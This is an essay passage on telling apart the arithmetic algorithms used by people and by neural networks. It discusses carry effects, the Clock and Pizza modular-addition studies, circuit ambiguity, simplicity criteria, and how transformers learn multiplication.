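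Two different mechanisms can also produce the same carry effect. One person might add column by column and need extra time to carry, while another might move along a mental number line and slow down at every multiple of ten. The second person passes 50, 60 and 70 when solving 41 + 38, and also passes 80 when solving 47 + 38. If passing a multiple of ten adds as much time as a carry, both people will be slower on 47 + 38 by the same amount.

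Anderson concluded that psychologists could not settle the debate about mental images without decisive physiological evidence. In 1979 Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn replied that he had understated how hard it is for one model to imitate another. A solver that decodes and re-encodes numbers at every step does extra work, which should take time or memory. Timing can also distinguish the two people in the example. The one who uses a number line should be slower on 47 + 38 than on 47 + 18, because they pass four multiples of ten instead of two. If they aren't slower, a theorist could assume that people jump over whole tens without slowing down, but the theory would explain little if it needed a new assumption like this for every new result.

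Biology further limits which theories of human arithmetic are plausible. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, so a mental act lasting half a second can't contain more than about a hundred steps in a row. A theory also has to describe something that a child can learn from practice. These constraints rule out many mechanisms that only imitate human behaviour, though more than one theory may still satisfy them.

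### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers can record everything that happens inside an openly released model, so they have the equivalent of the physiological evidence Anderson wanted. They can still disagree about which algorithm the model uses.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with the numbers 0 to 58. They compared a standard network with one whose attention was fixed to give every number equal weight. Both networks learned to add perfectly, and both represented numbers as points on circles.

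Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard network used the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. The network with fixed attention used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two numbers' points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the average is on.

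For example, on a 12-hour clock with radius 1, 0 is at an angle of 0° and each further hour adds 30°. Both 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 make 1, and the average of the two positions lies in the direction of 15° in each case. The first average is 0.97 from the centre, and the second is 0.26. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is always the centre. This is true of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

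The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a possible answer c. With w = 2πk/59, where the whole number k depends on the circle, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are normally highest for the correct sum, but only the Pizza score depends on the difference between a and b. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with fixed attention, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network combined several circles to compensate for the weak spots on each one. It solved 32.8% of the sums with one circle and 91.4% with three.

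Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between fixed and standard. As attention strength increased, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks may have used both. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had clean circles, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the others unexplained.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are really two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one strategy based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For instance, 85 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 and 7 when divided by 13. The networks use a less exact method, in which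 each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on one circle, and only the correct answer fits all the groups well. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in these networks. They studied 703 trained networks and models published by Zhong and colleagues. In both supposed types of network, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the filled disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts, and the neurons' activity depended on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence to be much weaker in the output of their Clock network, so the two types may still differ in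 degree.

The dispute is about small networks trained on a single task, so it isn't direct evidence of how GPT-J adds. However, the Clock and the Pizza differ in how they combine the two numbers, which is the step Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. If this step can be described in two ways even in the simplest networks, the claim that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm is more about the circles than about the operation that combines them.

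### Several explanations for one network

The Clock and the Pizza were proposed for different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

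There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues searched for such algorithms in two ways:

- They looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, then tried to assign a logical operation to each neuron. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.
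- They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, including when they changed those steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow these to one.

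These numbers overstate how many different algorithms there are, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, whereas an explanation of two-digit addition has to fit thousands of sums. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations, so a model that does many things may have fewer possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

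The researchers also discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Several may serve equally well for predicting or controlling the network, but deciding whether a model adds as people do requires choosing between them. For that purpose, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and describe two mechanisms as one. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for a single circuit using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found from additions alone scored −0.17 on the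 boxes, so the mixed circuit had combined two mechanisms without a drop in its score. A circuit found from a mixture of sums with and without carries could hide a similar difference, just as an average response time can hide a mixture of counting and memory. Rai and colleagues found no pair of addition variants whose circuits both failed on each other's problems, but they compared only five pairs.

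### What counts as the simplest explanation

If several explanations fit a carry effect, choosing the simplest one requires saying what "simplest" means, because the word can mean at least four things, which favour different explanations.

Simplicity can mean having the fewest mechanisms. By this measure, memorising every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 is simpler than using the column method, because it needs only retrieval, while the column method also needs a way to keep track of columns and a way to carry.

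If the simplest explanation is instead the shortest description, the column method does better. It requires 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, compared with a list of 10,000 answers. A full description must also cover the solver's mistakes, so the quantity to minimise is

L(theory) + L(data given the theory),

where L is the length of a description. This can favour a method that people don't use. The rule that a model looks only one column ahead is short, and it predicts most of Mistral's errors on short sums, which the column method would have to list as exceptions.

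A third idea comes from animal psychology, where Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental capacity if a lower one is enough. Morgan's canon seems to favour stored fragments or heuristics over an abstract procedure. However, applying it requires ranking capacities from lower to higher, and it is unclear where adding angles on a circle would rank. Morgan later clarified that the canon doesn't exclude a higher capacity if there is independent evidence for it.

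Finally, an explanation can be simple because it gives similar effects the same cause. The primatologist Frans de Waal used this idea to argue against strict readings of Morgan's canon. He reasoned that if two closely related species behave alike, they probably have similar mental processes, because both could have inherited them from a common ancestor. This reasoning is weaker for the carry effect, because people and language models have no common ancestor that could add. They share human text and decimal notation, so the common cause could just as well be imitation or the task itself as a shared algorithm.

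None of these principles can replace an experiment. They are more useful for deciding which explanation to test first.

In 2024 the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf used the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of denying that a model is competent because its strategy differs from ours. Morgan's canon can also encourage this mistake by making any method other than the human one seem like a lesser ability. Claude's combination of an estimate and a last digit is a way of adding if it works across a wide range of sums. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against overlooking obstacles that prevent a model from showing what it can do. Writing long numbers without commas was such an obstacle for GPT-3.5.

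### Stored fragments and multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that language models solve multi-digit multiplication problems by matching them with pieces of solutions from their training data, without learning a general method. At that time, GPT-4 solved only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers.

To test this, they divided each multiplication into the steps of the school method. For 7 × 49, the solver works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. A fragment is any value in this calculation together with all the steps that lead to it. The calculation for 7 × 59 shares the fragment that ends with the carried 6, but not the one that ends with 34, because its next step is 7 × 5 + 6 = 41.

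Dziri and colleagues then compared problems that models got right with problems they got wrong. The fragments needed to solve the first group had occurred more often in the training data. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when its training included written steps. When it did solve four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers followed written steps that contained at least one error. The model can't have obtained those answers by following its written steps correctly.

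Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that the link with frequency is only a correlation, because they couldn't examine the models' internal activity. Common fragments may also be easier to compute, for instance if they involve fewer carries. Reusing fragments is also part of the human method, since a person doing long multiplication remembers that 7 × 9 is 63. The fragment explanation describes a different mechanism from the human one only if the model relies on larger fragments and can't combine small ones in new ways.

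Later models did much better when they could write more. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 97.8% of multiplications with maximal reasoning but only 14.2% with minimal reasoning, when the first 15 significant digits had to be right. GPT-5 can't have reached the higher figure by memorising solutions to whole problems, because there are far too many to store.

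*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained on multiplication problems, only a tenth or a quarter of which included written steps. Before reinforcement learning, the models got almost nothing right when they always chose the most likely next token. Afterwards, they wrote longer answers and reached 100%. In some runs, randomly sampled answers had already been right about as often as the training examples included steps. These models could apparently multiply before reinforcement learning but seldom wrote out the steps they needed, which is the kind of obstacle Millière and Rathkopf describe.

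Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the internal workings of a model that multiplies without writing any steps. They trained a two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication, gradually deleting the written steps from the training data, as Deng and colleagues had done with GPT-2. Their model reached 100% accuracy, while the same network trained only on answers stayed below 1%.

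To see what the model has to compute, number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. For column k of the answer, the solver adds all the products that belong there and the carry r from the column to the right:

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (for all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁.

The solver writes the last digit of ĉₖ, the total for column k including any carry, in the answer and carries the rest to the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 = 3, plus the carried 1, which makes 4. The answer is 408.

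In the successful model, each attention head in the first layer attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier token position. Heads in the second layer then collected the products needed for the next digit. A probe could recover ĉₖ, which includes the carry, much more accurately from this model than from the unsuccessful one. The unsuccessful model learned the digits at both ends of the answer but not the ones in the middle, which depend on the most products. When Bai and colleagues trained a network to predict ĉₖ as well as the answer, it learned to multiply without any written steps.

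These results show that a small transformer can learn a general method similar to long multiplication, so the earlier failures weren't due to a fixed limit. They don't show that models find this method on their own, because both successful networks received intermediate results from the human procedure during training. The evidence for the mechanism also comes mostly from probes and attention patterns. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to writing the problem as a single line of text. If the products are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. People who multiply on paper also arrange the digits in two dimensions.

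### Tests that separate the explanations

New problems are the best way to test whether a solver relies on stored answers. An unfamiliar notation is especially useful because it changes which sums need a carry. Base 4 uses only the digits 0 to 3, so 3 + 2 is written 11 and needs a carry that it wouldn't need in base 10. People found base-4 sums harder when they required more carries. If a model relies on stored decimal sums, its errors should instead follow the decimal carries or the frequency of the digits. Even if the model also made more errors on base-4 sums with more carries, the task itself could be the cause, since any solver has to handle the extra information.

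Interventions can help distinguish a shared algorithm from shared task demands if the theory of human arithmetic predicts their effects. Dalton's swaps in Olmo were a test of this kind, since the column method predicts exactly how the answer should change. As a control, the same intervention should have no effect on a sum such as 4,321 + 1,248, which has no carry to remove. Weakening an estimate of the sum's size could also make some answers ten too low, but this should happen mainly when the estimate is already close to the point where another answer would be nearer. Removing a carry should have this effect wherever there is a carry. The evidence for a shared mechanism would be stronger still if partly weakening a carry produced the errors that people make when a second task loads their working memory.

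Comparing errors requires people and models to solve the same sums. One measure, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image recognition in people and neural networks, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where "agreement" means that both solvers are right or both are wrong. If a person and a model each solve 90% of a set of sums, they will agree on 82% of them by chance, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and the networks they tested agreed little more than chance would predict, even when their accuracy was similar.

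A high κ could mean only that both solvers fail on long sums, so the sums should be equally long and need the same number of carries. κ also doesn't depend on which wrong answers the solvers give. If a person answers 75 to 47 + 38 and a model answers 86, they count as agreeing, although they probably made different mistakes. Researchers should therefore also check whether the person and the model give the same wrong answers about as often as two people do.
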